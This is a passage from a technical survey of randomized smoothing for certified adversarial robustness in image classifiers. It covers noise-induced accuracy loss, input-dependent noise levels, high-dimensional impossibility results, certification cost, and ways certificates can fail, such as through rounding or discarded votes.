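| 25 | 78–96% | 65–93% | 52–81% | 27–72% |
| 50 | 68–97% | 48–84% | 0–87% | 3–64% |

Using 10 or 25 copies improved accuracy on the worst class at every noise level, though less at high σ. With 50 copies, that accuracy collapsed at σ = 0.5 and above. Mohapatra and colleagues see this as a sign that noisy training has the wrong objective. They report no spread over repeated runs for this experiment, so the collapse could also be a training failure.

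### Lost information and moved boundaries

Smoothing can lower clean accuracy even if the base classifier is perfect on clean inputs. In the plane, a class that occupies a disc of radius 0.25 disappears at σ = 0.25, because its radius is less than 1.18σ. This loss comes entirely from the movement of the boundary, and training could undo it. If the base classifier assigned the class a disc of radius 0.37 instead, the smoothed classifier would assign it the correct disc of radius 0.25.

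Noise also destroys information. When the noisy copies of two images overlap, a network that sees one copy at a time can't tell which image it came from, so its best guess is the class that produces such copies more often. Mohapatra and colleagues analyse a one-dimensional example of this. In a version with concrete numbers, half of the data are at 0 and belong to class A, while class B has 45% of the data at −0.1 and 5% at 1.

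At σ = 0.1, an ideal classifier that labels each noisy copy separately, followed by a vote over those labels, gets every point right. At σ = 0.25, the copies of the points at −0.1 and 0 overlap so much that A is the better guess everywhere from −0.12 to 0.62. A then wins the vote at −0.1 by 52% to 48%. Accuracy on class B drops from 100% to 10%, while accuracy on class A stays at 100%.

This loss too was avoidable. With the same noise, if the base classifier returned A between −0.05 and 0.5, the correct class would win every vote. That classifier would make more errors on single copies, so ordinary noise training would not produce it. Mohapatra and colleagues describe this mismatch between training, which rewards correct answers on individual copies, and clean accuracy, which depends only on which class wins the vote.

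Neither study measures how much each cause contributes in real networks, but the results of Carlini and colleagues give an upper limit on the loss that noise makes unavoidable. At σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, the clean accuracy of their denoiser and classifier fell from 88.6% to 77.1%. Lost information therefore accounts for at most 11.5 points for that classifier, and a better denoiser might recover some of them. The smoothed ResNet-50 from 2019 reached only 57% at the same σ, which means much of its error came from the network itself.

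The certification rule lowers measured accuracy further because it abstains when no class has a clear majority. Súkeník and colleagues counted abstentions separately, using the procedure of Cohen and colleagues:

| σ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 81.4% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| 0.25 | 74.8% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| 0.50 | 65.2% | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| 1.00 | 47.2% | 29.0% | 23.8% |

Accuracy fell by 34 points between the lowest and highest noise levels, as abstentions rose by 25 points and wrong answers by only 9. On some of the images where the classifier abstained, the correct class must have led with less than half of the votes. Estimating the runner-up's share as well, or using more noisy copies for the prediction, would recover part of the lost accuracy.

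### Choosing σ for each input

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that schemes that let σ depend on the input try to use little noise near the decision boundary and more noise further from it. In 2020, Alfarra and colleagues proposed searching at each input for the σ with the largest certified radius, then reporting that radius. Súkeník and colleagues show with a simple counterexample that such radii can be wrong.

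Suppose a base classifier in the plane returns class 1 inside a disc of radius 1 around the origin and class 0 everywhere else. For an input 50 away from the origin, almost all noisy copies miss the disc, and the computed radius keeps growing with σ, reaching about 390 at σ = 100. But at the origin, a search that starts from a small σ will settle on a value below 0.25, where nearly all noisy copies are classified as 1. The origin is therefore assigned class 1, although it is well inside the supposedly certified radius for class 0. That radius would be valid only if the system also used σ = 100 at the origin.

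Even a slight difference in σ can break the guarantee. In high dimensions, nearly all noise vectors drawn at a given σ have about the same length. On CIFAR-10, these lengths almost always fall between 26.6 and 28.8 at σ = 0.5, and between 24.0 and 25.9 at σ = 0.45. A base classifier could return one class at the longer distances from an input and another at the shorter ones. Lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.45 would then reverse the vote even if the input didn't change.

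Súkeník and colleagues generalise the worst-case argument of Cohen and colleagues to two inputs with different noise levels. The worst base classifier then has a ball, rather than a half-space, as one of its regions. If the top class has 99.9% of the votes, no certificate is possible between the two inputs, however close they are, when the second σ is less than 0.908 times the first on MNIST, 0.953 times on CIFAR-10 or 0.994 times on ImageNet. Real certificates need the two σ values to be closer still. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises the same concern about other methods whose noise changes with the perturbation.

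One repair is to let σ change only slowly. Súkeník and colleagues require

|log σ(x) − log σ(x′)| ≤ r‖x − x′‖

and compute the certificate for the most extreme values of σ that this allows at each distance. With r = 0.01, their setting for CIFAR-10, σ can change by only about 1% over a distance of 1. They make σ larger for inputs far from their nearest training images. This certified more images than constant smoothing at σ = 0.12 and 0.25, mainly at radii where the constant method reaches its sampling limit, but was generally worse at σ = 0.5. It made no significant difference to clean accuracy or to the imbalance between classes, and numerical problems ruled out ImageNet.

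Another repair is to store earlier inputs. The system reserves a ball around each input it has certified, gives the same answer to any later input that falls inside, and trims new balls so they don't overlap old ones. The certificates then hold within one session, but the answers depend on the order in which inputs arrive, which an attacker could exploit. Two phones running the same classifier would also have to share their stored inputs. Súkeník and colleagues add that on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, such a system could give every image a radius of 4 or 5, probably with no overlaps. These radii would not measure the network's robustness.

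Jeong and Shin's cascade and Sun and colleagues' dual smoothing both work without stored inputs. In a direct comparison, Jeong and Shin report considerably larger certified radii than Súkeník and colleagues, and a better trade-off between radius and accuracy. Sun and colleagues say that a proof based on Lipschitz continuity lets them vary σ outside the certified ball, but the original theorem would also suffice because σ is constant inside the ball.

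To train the network that picks σ, Sun and colleagues estimate each training image's certified radius at every allowed σ, using only 100 noisy copies, and label the image with the σ that gives the largest radius. They smooth this network with noise at least as large as the largest σ it can choose, so that its own certificate doesn't limit the final radius. The network therefore has to work on very noisy images, though choosing among a few noise levels may require less detail than classifying the image.

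### Adversarial training and the length of the boundary

Adversarial training also makes boundaries more regular, for a different reason. With two classes and an attacker who can move an input by up to ε, a classifier fails on every input that it already gets wrong, and on every correctly classified input within ε of the boundary. The error under attack is therefore

clean error + share of the data that is classified correctly but lies within ε of the boundary

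For small ε, the second term is about ε times the length of the boundary (surface area in higher dimensions), weighted by the data density along it. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) uses this kind of penalty to show that an adversary always makes the optimal boundary more regular, even if the best classifier without an adversary has an irregular one. *Regularity guarantees for adversarially robust learning* (Morris) finds that when the data density is continuous and bounded, the optimal boundary has no corners or cusps and its curvature changes continuously.

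Motion by mean curvature shortens a boundary as fast as possible, so the two defences are related. *Adversarial Classification* (2020) calculates how the optimal boundary moves as ε grows from zero. The boundary shortens and shifts towards where there is less data, though its motion is not exactly mean curvature flow. In *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024) prove that a modified form of adversarial training does approximate a weighted mean curvature flow as ε approaches zero. They suggest that adversarial training may work because it shortens the boundary locally.

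The vote moves a boundary according to its shape alone, while adversarial training takes the data into account. Suppose a class fills a disc of radius 0.25, and the nearest data from the other class are 0.45 from its centre. Adversarial training with ε just under 0.1 can put the boundary at radius 0.35, in the empty ring between the classes, without losing accuracy. If the same classifier then votes over noisy copies at σ = 0.3, the class's whole region disappears, because the vote removes any disc with a radius below 0.353.

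Georgiev and Franken found jagged boundaries in networks that resist attack, which may seem to conflict with these results. The difference probably arises because the theory assumes a known data density and, for the flow results, a very small ε, whereas a real network has only a finite set of training images. The penalty is zero between those images, so the boundary can wind freely there, provided it stays at least ε away from every image.

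## Why does the guarantee weaken for other norms and in high dimension?

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian noise, the perturbations a vote share can rule out as successful attacks form exactly an l2 ball. The region guaranteed under any other norm has to fit inside that ball.

The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. It is never smaller than the l2 norm, so a certified l2 radius of R is also a certified l1 radius of R. But an l∞ attacker can change all d values by ε at once, which gives a perturbation of l2 length ε√d. The largest l∞ ball that fits inside the certified l2 ball therefore has radius R/√d.

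On CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4, so an l2 radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to 2.3/255 per pixel value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and √d is 388. A radius of 1 then covers only 0.66/255, less than one brightness level. At this size, covering the usual 8/255 requires an l2 radius of 12.2. Since a unanimous vote among 100,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of at most 3.81σ, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

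### Matching the noise to the norm

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, worked out which noise suits which norm. Suppose the noise is spread evenly over some solid shape around the input. A perturbation shifts the shape, and the attacker can gain at most the votes in the part of the shifted shape that lies outside the original. For a small shift, the volume of that part is the length of the shift times the area of the shadow the shape casts in that direction. An l1 attacker does best by putting the whole perturbation into one pixel, which shifts the shape along a coordinate axis. Against this attacker, a cube keeps the gain smallest among shapes of equal volume.

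A cube corresponds to independent uniform noise between −λ and λ on every pixel. An l1 perturbation of size r pushes at most a share r/(2λ) of the cube outside its old position. If the winning class has a vote share of q, its l1 radius is therefore 2λ(q − ½). Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, gives −b·ln(2(1 − q)), where b is its scale. Gaussian noise gives the familiar σΦ⁻¹(q). With the same standard deviation σ per pixel, the l1 radii are:

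| Vote share | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.35σ | 0.25σ | 0.16σ |
| 80% | 1.04σ | 0.84σ | 0.65σ |
| 90% | 1.39σ | 1.28σ | 1.14σ |
| 99% | 1.70σ | 2.33σ | 2.77σ |
| 99.9% | 1.73σ | 3.09σ | 4.39σ |

Uniform noise is best when the vote is close, and Laplace noise when it is nearly unanimous. Yang and colleagues prove uniform noise optimal only for inputs whose winning class barely has a majority, but in their experiments it beat Laplace noise at every l1 radius they report. On ImageNet, it certified 49% of images at radius 1 and 25% at radius 4, compared with 40% and 14% for Laplace noise. Yang and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius, so uniform noise could make up for its low maximum certified radius with a larger λ.

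For l2 attackers, the best shape for the noise is a ball, and none of the alternatives tested beat Gaussian noise. For l∞ attackers, the best shape is a solid with very many faces, which a ball approximates well in high dimension. Changing the shape of the noise therefore gains little over using Gaussian noise and dividing the l2 radius by √d.

### Three impossibility results

Three papers from 2020 prove that this limit is fundamental to certificates based on the vote share, for every lp norm with p above 2. (The lp norm is the p-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|^p, and it approaches the l∞ norm as p grows.)

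*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) assumes that every pixel gets independent noise from the same distribution. For a large class of such distributions, the largest lp radius that smoothing can certify falls with the input dimension d at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), or 1/√d for l∞.

A base classifier that uses only an image's average pixel value shows where this rate comes from. Independent noise mostly cancels in the average, leaving a standard deviation of σ/√d, but an attacker who raises every pixel by ε moves the average by ε. At σ = 0.25, noise typically moves the average by 1.15/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.16/255 on a 224 by 224 image, so a much smaller ε can be distinguished from noise on the larger image. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. It implies that,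 with symmetric noise of any shape and a vote share of q, no certificate based on that share can exceed an l∞ radius of (σ/√d)·√(q/(1 − q)). For a 99% vote at σ = 0.25, this bound is 1.6/255 at the larger image size.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence. They require smoothing to protect every possible base classifier within an lp radius ε whenever the winner leads the runner-up by more than a gap g in vote share. The average noise variance per pixel must then be at least

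ε²·d^(1 − 2/p)·(1 − g)/(800g²)

They also show that the variance must grow as d^(1 − 2/p) for at least 99% of the pixels, so the noise cannot be confined to a few of them. For l∞, the variance grows in proportion to d.

The proof starts from the fact that if no base classifier may react to a permitted shift, no statistical test can reliably detect it. The noise must therefore hide the shift, so its standard deviation in the shift's direction must be proportional to the shift's length. The longest permitted shifts have l2 length ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p), and at least d/2 of them can be chosen perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras' theorem, the noise variances needed in these directions add up. To extend the result from the average to nearly all pixels, Blum and colleagues remove the noisiest pixel and repeat the argument on the rest.

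The bound's growth rate with dimension matters more than its constant, which is loose. For an l∞ radius of 8/255 and a gap of 10 percentage points, the bound requires a typical noise level of 0.58 per pixel on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on 224 by 224 images. For the same radius and a gap of 98 points, it requires only 0.06 on the larger images, but Gaussian noise with two classes would need σ = 5.2.

The result of Yang and colleagues is the most general in one respect, because the noise may depend on the input in any way. They consider two classes and impose two conditions:

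- If a class has a vote share of at least ½ + s at an input, it keeps at least half the votes everywhere within a distance ε.
- For any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier has vote shares that differ by at least a fixed amount ℓ.

If s is small enough relative to ℓ, then ε can be at most a constant for the l1 and l2 norms, and at most a constant times 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) for lp norms with p above 2.

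Their proof treats smoothing as a map from inputs to noise distributions. The first condition keeps nearby inputs close together and the second keeps distant inputs apart, so the map must roughly preserve distances. But the two spaces have incompatible geometries. If d perturbations each change a different pixel by 1, their sum has an l∞ length of 1, whatever their signs. In the space of distributions, the typical length of the corresponding sum must grow at least as fast as √d. The map therefore has to distort distances by a factor of about √d.

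Yang and colleagues' second condition is quite demanding for l∞, although they call it very mild. Two images that differ in a single pixel, black in one and white in the other, are 1 apart in l∞ distance. The noise must therefore leave that difference detectable, even though recognising a dog in a large photograph does not depend on any single pixel.

### Do larger images tolerate more noise?

Cohen and colleagues argued that high resolution is less of a problem than it appears, because larger images remain recognisable under more noise. Enlarging a 32 by 32 image to 224 by 224 can turn each pixel into a block of 49 identical pixels. Averaging each block divides the noise's standard deviation by 7, so noise of σ = 1.75 on the large image is no worse than σ = 0.25 on the small one, and a certified l2 radius of 0.5 becomes 3.5. Both radii allow every pixel value to change by up to 2.3/255,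 so the l∞ guarantee doesn't weaken.

This is consistent with Blum and colleagues' theorem, since the noise per pixel did have to grow with √d. But if neighbouring pixels repeat the same information, such noise need not eventually dominate the useful information in an image, as Blum and colleagues conclude it will.

A later result seems to contradict Cohen and colleagues more directly. Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, in *Completing the Picture* (2021), extended the impossibility results to the l2 norm and concluded that the certified radius scales as 1/√d for any noise distribution symmetric about the origin. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, restate the bound as

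R < (5/√d)·L(q)

where L(q) is the length that the noise vector stays below with probability q, the vote share. (A tiny correction to q makes no practical difference.) But L(q) also depends on d. For Gaussian noise it is close to σ√d, so the two square roots cancel. With a 99.9% vote, the bound is 5.2σ on CIFAR-10 and 5.0σ at 224 by 224, and the standard certificate gives 3.1σ at both sizes.

The bound falls as 1/√d only if the total length of the noise stays fixed while the number of pixels grows, which means reducing σ. Xia and colleagues do this in their illustration by setting σ = 1/√d. The three claims about l2 radii therefore hold different things constant:

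| Held fixed as d grows | σ | l2 radius | l∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise left after averaging each block | grows as √d | grows as √d | constant |
| Noise per pixel | constant | constant | falls as 1/√d |
| Total length of the noise | falls as 1/√d | falls as 1/√d | falls as 1/d |

The first row describes an ideal case, in which the extra pixels add no detail and the classifier needs none, and real results fall well short of it. With plain noise training, the smoothed classifiers of 2019 certified 43% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5. Perfect scaling would allow a similar share at radius 3.5 on ImageNet, but the classifiers certified only 12% there even at radius 3. The comparison is imperfect because ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes and the noise went no higher than σ = 1.0. But it fits the observation in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues,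 2022) that l2 radii are similar across datasets of different image sizes.

### Ways around the barrier

*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) found plenty of theory about this problem but few remedies. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still computes the standard certificate from the vote share alone. A certificate can avoid the impossibility results only by using more information about the base classifier or by restricting the kinds of base classifier it covers.

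The runner-up's vote share is the easiest extra information to use, and it helps most when σ is large, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes. But it doesn't remove the barrier, because current certificates bound the winner's and runner-up's shares separately, so the argument of Yang and colleagues still applies.

Double sampling, the method of Li and colleagues, also measures the winning class's vote share under a second noise distribution, so the certificate no longer relies on a single vote share. With only one vote share, the worst case is a base classifier with a flat boundary, which makes some errors even on short noise vectors. If the actual base classifier makes no errors on a second sample of only short noise vectors, it can't be that worst case, and the remaining worst case is less harmful.

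In principle this can restore growth with √d. Suppose the base classifier is right on all noise vectors up to a certain length, and a fixed share of Gaussian noise stays below that length. For large enough d, Li and colleagues prove an l2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d, which is 7.8σ for 224 by 224 images. This bound corresponds to a constant l∞ radius of 0.02σ.

The proof needs a different noise distribution because Gaussian noise vectors in high dimension all have nearly the same length. A class that fills only a ball of about that radius would lose the vote after a shift proportional to √d, so no certificate could guarantee the prediction against that shift. Li and colleagues therefore use noise whose length varies far more. On ImageNet, the standard deviation of its squared length is 50% of the mean, compared with 0.4% for Gaussian noise.

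A finite sample cannot establish that the classifier never makes errors on short noise. Li and colleagues found that allowing for sampling error quickly suppresses the √d growth. With 100,000 noisy copies, double sampling still certified consistently larger radii than the standard method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and more copies widened the gap. They also report that earlier certificates using the size of the gradient gained relatively little and needed many samples.

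Xia and colleagues instead split the image into two sub-images. (Their dual smoothing is unrelated to that of Sun and colleagues.) From every block of 2 by 2 pixels, one sub-image takes one diagonal and the other sub-image takes the other. A separate classifier votes on noisy copies of each half, and the class with the highest average vote share wins. If the winner's shares are q₁ and q₂, the certified radius is

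R = (σ/√2)·(Φ⁻¹(q₁) + Φ⁻¹(q₂))

With equal shares, this is √2 times the usual radius. The attacker has to overcome both votes together, and the smallest perturbation that does so is split equally between the halves.

This method drops the assumption that the base classifier can be any function of the whole image, but the gain of √2 doesn't grow with d. Raising σ by √2 in ordinary smoothing would increase the radius just as much. In an area of even colour, it would also cost about the same information as hiding half the pixels, since averaging two neighbouring pixels reduces the noise by √2. The fair comparison is therefore between dual smoothing at σ = 0.18 and 0.36 and ordinary smoothing at 0.25 and 0.5, taking the better result at each radius:

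| Dataset and training | Radius 0.5, ordinary | Radius 0.5, dual | Radius 1, ordinary | Radius 1, dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise training | 42.4% | 50.2% | 22.2% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency regularisation | 57.2% | 59.2% | 36.3% | 37.2% |
| ImageNet, noise training | 48.4% | 52.0% | 38.0% | 38.4% |
| ImageNet, consistency regularisation | 54.0% | 58.4% | 42.2% | 44.1% |

Dual smoothing does better in every comparison, but the ImageNet figures come from only 500 images and the gains at radius 1 are small. The improvement may come more from combining two classifiers than from the lower dimension.

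Xia and colleagues report their largest gain with a diffusion denoiser, from 57.8% to 67.9% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5. However, they recombine the two noisy halves before denoising, arguing that a perturbation aimed at the classifier hardly affects the denoiser. Each classifier's input then depends on both halves, which violates the theorem's assumptions, so these figures aren't proven certificates.

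*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) keeps only the directions in which the training images vary most, known as the principal components. The method projects the image onto these directions, adds noise there, reconstructs an image and classifies it. The result is the same as ordinary smoothing with a base classifier that projects its input first, because the projection would discard the noise in all other directions. But the certificate is different, because it is now based partly on the fact that the classifier ignores those directions. The certified set is a cylinder, with a ball of radius R in the directions kept and no limit in the others.

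Protection in the discarded directions is useful because, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Pfrommer and colleagues fooled classifiers that lacked the projection by perturbing features that contribute nothing to accuracy. But the projection doesn't increase the l2 radius, since an attacker can still perturb the image within the kept directions. It probably improves the l∞ guarantee little either, because a uniform change in brightness, which is among the longest perturbations an l∞ bound allows, is likely to lie mostly within the kept directions.

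Pfrommer and colleagues measure their gain by the volume of the certified set within the range of valid images, and this volume is many orders of magnitude larger than for earlier methods. But volume exaggerates differences in high dimension. Increasing the radius of a ball by 1% in 3,072 dimensions multiplies its volume by about 19 trillion.

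## What does a guarantee cost to compute, and can it be relied on?

Randomised smoothing needs far more network runs to certify a radius than to predict a class. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used a single graphics card to classify ImageNet images in 0.15 seconds each by a vote over 100 noisy copies, which gave 65% clean accuracy. Certifying one image took 100,000 copies and 110 seconds. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would take about 64 days on the same card.

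A developer can certify a test set once, report the certified accuracy and then answer each new input with a vote that takes less computation, but those answers have no individual certificates. A system that acts only on certified answers has to certify every input as it arrives, including any that an attacker has already changed. A certificate is still useful for a changed input. Suppose an attacker can move an input by less than r, and the received input has a certified radius of at least r. Because distance is symmetric, the original input lies inside the certified ball, so it would have got the same answer.

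The noisy copies don't depend on one another, so many processors can share the work, but small devices don't have many processors. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 691 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, a credit-card-sized computer, even with a compact network.

### Why large radii need so many copies

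Even when all n copies agree, the lower bound on the vote share is only α^(1/n). This equals e^(−ln(1/α)/n), or about 1 − ln(1/α)/n when n is large. For α = 0.001, ln(1/α) is about 6.9, so after n unanimous votes the base classifier could still be wrong on about 6.9/n of all noisy copies.

A certified radius of tσ requires this share to be no larger than 1 − Φ(t), the upper tail of the normal distribution. For large t, that tail is about e^(−t²/2)/(t√(2π)). Setting the two equal and ignoring the slowly changing factor t√(2π) gives

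t ≈ √(2 ln(n/6.9))

The radius therefore grows only as the square root of the logarithm of n. (The approximation is a little high, giving 4.4 instead of 3.8 at n = 100,000.) The exact formula gives the following minimum numbers of copies, with times based on the 1.1 milliseconds per copy that Cohen and colleagues' figures imply:

| Certified radius | Unanimous copies needed | Time per ImageNet image |
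|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 | 0.04 seconds |
| 2σ | 301 | 0.3 seconds |
| 3σ | 5,114 | 6 seconds |
| 4σ | about 218,000 | 4 minutes |
| 5σ | about 24 million | 7 hours |

Greater confidence requires relatively little extra computation. Reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles ln(1/α), and so only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius.

### Stopping early without weakening the guarantee

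Many images can be certified without the full sample. If a system only has to establish that the radius is at least σ, 40 unanimous votes are enough, and so are 53 out of 54. But it can't check after every vote and stop at the first favourable result, because each extra check raises the chance of a false guarantee. One solution is to plan ten checks in advance and give each a tenth of the permitted failure probability, which raises the number of unanimous votes required from 40 to 54. Another is to use a confidence sequence, a lower bound that holds at every sample size at once, so the system can stop at any point.

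In 2024, Voracek published a method based on confidence sequences. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, it cut certification time from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, while certified accuracy stayed within one percentage point of ordinary sampling at every radius. An earlier method that sets a sample size for each image took 6.6 and 109.9 seconds. With a valid stopping rule, the probability of certifying too large a radius is still at most α for each input separately.

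### Predicting the vote with a second network

Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, train a surrogate network to predict the result of the vote from one pass over the clean image:

1. For every training image, classify 10,000 noisy copies and record the vote shares.
2. Start from a copy of the base classifier and train its final part to predict those shares.
3. On held-out images, measure how far the surrogate's top share q exceeds a sampled lower bound on the true share of the same class.
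4. Choose an offset δ that covers this excess on about 75% of the held-out images.
5. For a new image, report the radius σΦ⁻¹(q − δ).

Steps 3 and 4 are a form of conformal calibration, which uses held-out examples to turn predictions into bounds with a known error rate. On four image datasets, RRISE's certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of sampling's. On CIFAR-10, it certified 70.3% of images, compared with 70.9% for sampling. Including the preparation, RRISE takes less computation than sampling after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs, or after about 200,000 on CIFAR-10 when compared with adaptive sampling.

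The guarantee is much weaker than the usual one. For a new image from the same distribution as the held-out images, q − δ is a valid lower bound on the true vote share with a probability of at least 75%. Park and colleagues allowed the sampling method the same 25% chance of error in their comparison, whereas Cohen and colleagues allowed 0.1%. The 25% is measured over all images, including those that get no certificate. On Tiny ImageNet, RRISE correctly certified only 27.4% of images, so the errors could in principle affect a large part of the certified images. Park and colleagues state that the bound holds with 75% probability whenever the radius is positive, but their proof doesn't establish this.

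The guarantee also doesn't extend to attacked inputs. Park and colleagues assume that new inputs statistically resemble the held-out ones, and an attacked image may not. The certified radius also applies to the smoothed classifier, while the system returns the surrogate's answer. An attacker who stays within the radius can't change the result of the vote, but the system gets that protection only if it runs the vote. The surrogate processes the image only once, without noise, and might still be fooled.

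### A proxy that is right on average

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* also replaces certification with a single pass, but its guarantee covers attacked inputs. The system still chooses its answer by a vote over 50 noisy copies of the input. To decide whether to certify that answer at a fixed radius r, the system adds noise to the input once more, and the proxy approves the answer if its score exceeds a threshold λ.

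To set λ, the method takes 200 to 500 unlabelled clean images and runs the ordinary certificate on each. Only images that fail this certificate can count as false approvals. The method then picks the lowest λ at which the proxy approves few enough of those images. If the permitted rate is α, the rate on clean images has to stay below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ)

because a perturbation of length r could then raise it to α at most. This is the same bound that limits how much a perturbation can change a vote share, applied here to the probability of approval.

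The guarantee is that, on average over clean inputs, calibration sets and noise, the proxy approves an answer that the perturbation has changed in at most a share α of cases. The attacker may know the weights but not the noise drawn at prediction time. There is no guarantee for any particular image or class, and an unlucky calibration set can push the rate above α. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and α = 5%, the results were:

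| Radius | Permitted rate on clean images | Measured false approvals | Certified by sampling | Certified by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 1.3% | 64.9% | 46.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 54.7% | 29.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | – | 45.5% | – |

The last two columns include wrong answers. At radius 0.75, the calibration set is too small to support any threshold, because the method always counts one extra error as a precaution. One error in 501 images is 0.2%, and it would take about 1,200 images to lower that to the permitted rate.

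The proxy reduces the number of network runs per image from 2,000 to 51. The system can also use it as a first stage and run the full certificate only when the proxy rejects an answer. At radius 0.14, this certified 72.4% of images with an average of 829 runs. The guarantee permits false approvals on up to 5% of all inputs. At radius 0.5, the proxy approves 29% of inputs, so the guarantee would allow about one approval in six to be false, although the measured rate was far lower. The paper recommends the method for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets. Networks with limited slopes need only one pass and give a guarantee for each input.

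### A confidence interval around an approximation

Laplace-bridged smoothing, from Lin and colleagues, uses no noisy copies. It treats the network's features as a linear function of the noise, which gives an approximate Gaussian distribution for the logits. It replaces that Gaussian with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities. It then draws 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet, counts how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and uses that count in place of the votes in the usual certificate. On the Raspberry Pi, this took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

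The confidence interval covers the share under the Dirichlet distribution, not the smoothed classifier's true vote share. More draws only make the estimate of the Dirichlet share more precise. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the one from Gaussian logits when the logits vary little, but their bound contains an unspecified constant and omits the error from treating the features as linear. That error could be large, since noise at σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image an ℓ2 distance of about 28, far beyond the range where a linear approximation of a deep network is plausible.

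Their own results suggest that the approximation fails badly. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, with σ = 0.5, ordinary sampling certified the correct class for 8.4% of images at radius 0, while Laplace-bridged smoothing certified it for 85.4%. Sampling with 100,000 copies can certify any share above about 50.5%, so for at least 77% of the images the new method claimed a majority that the actual vote almost certainly did not give. At radius 1, which requires a 97.7% share, the figures were 0.0% and 75.2%. Lin and colleagues present the difference as stronger certified robustness, but most of these certificates conflict with the vote. Although the method may be a fast heuristic, it doesn't guarantee anything about the smoothed classifier.

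### Rounding and discarded votes

A guarantee can also fail because the program departs slightly from the theorem's assumptions. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, in which noisy copies of two nearby inputs can take the same values with slightly different probabilities, but computers round their numbers. As an exaggerated example, suppose a program draws noise only in steps of 0.01. A pixel value of 0.500 then produces copies such as 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, while 0.505 produces copies such as 0.495, 0.505 and 0.515. A base classifier that reads the third decimal place can tell which input any single copy came from, so it can vote unanimously for class A on one input and class B on the other. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, the procedure certifies a radius of 0.95, yet a change of 0.005 reverses the answer.

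Real rounding steps are much finer, and ordinary training is unlikely to make a network depend on the last digits. But someone could deliberately build a model that obtains false certificates. To prevent this, the program can use the same fixed grid for all inputs and draw each grid value with the probability that exact Gaussian noise would produce it after rounding. The rounding then counts as the first step of the base classifier, so the theorem still applies, since it holds for any base classifier. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that work on differential privacy, which also relies on added noise, has already had to deal with rounding errors and floating-point attacks.

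Some systems discard noisy copies on which the network's output is unclear and count votes only from the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows why the usual formula for the guarantee then fails. The formula's proof limits how fast the probability of a fixed event can change as the input moves. A class's share of the retained votes is a ratio of two such probabilities. The limit doesn't apply to this ratio, because its denominator, the probability of keeping a copy, also changes as the input moves.

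Khilji and colleagues' simplest counterexample has one dimension and σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy copies below −1, which belong to class 0, and above 1, which belong to class 1. For an input at −0.1, 18.4% of copies land in the first region and 13.6% in the second. Class 0 therefore gets 57.6% of the retained votes, and the usual formula certifies a radius of 0.19. But the classifier is symmetric around 0, so its answer changes there, only 0.1 from the input. They also report verified label changes inside such radii for AuditVotes, a published defence with a confidence filter.

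The repair needs no additional network runs and leaves the answers unchanged. It divides by the number of all copies, including the discarded ones, and puts the resulting shares into the formula for several classes:

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = 0.1

which is exactly the distance to the boundary. The correction can be large. If a filter discards nine copies in ten and one of two classes gets 90% of the rest, the usual formula gives 1.28σ and the repaired one 0.49σ.

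Some filters do not need this correction. Khilji and colleagues prove that the usual formula still holds if the retained region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For other filters, a bound on the spread of the retained copies can justify a larger radius than the repaired formula, as it did for a filter they tested on CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set for CIFAR-10 classifiers. Changing noisy copies is also harmless if the same rule applies to every copy and discards none, as with a denoiser.

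### Forcing the system to abstain

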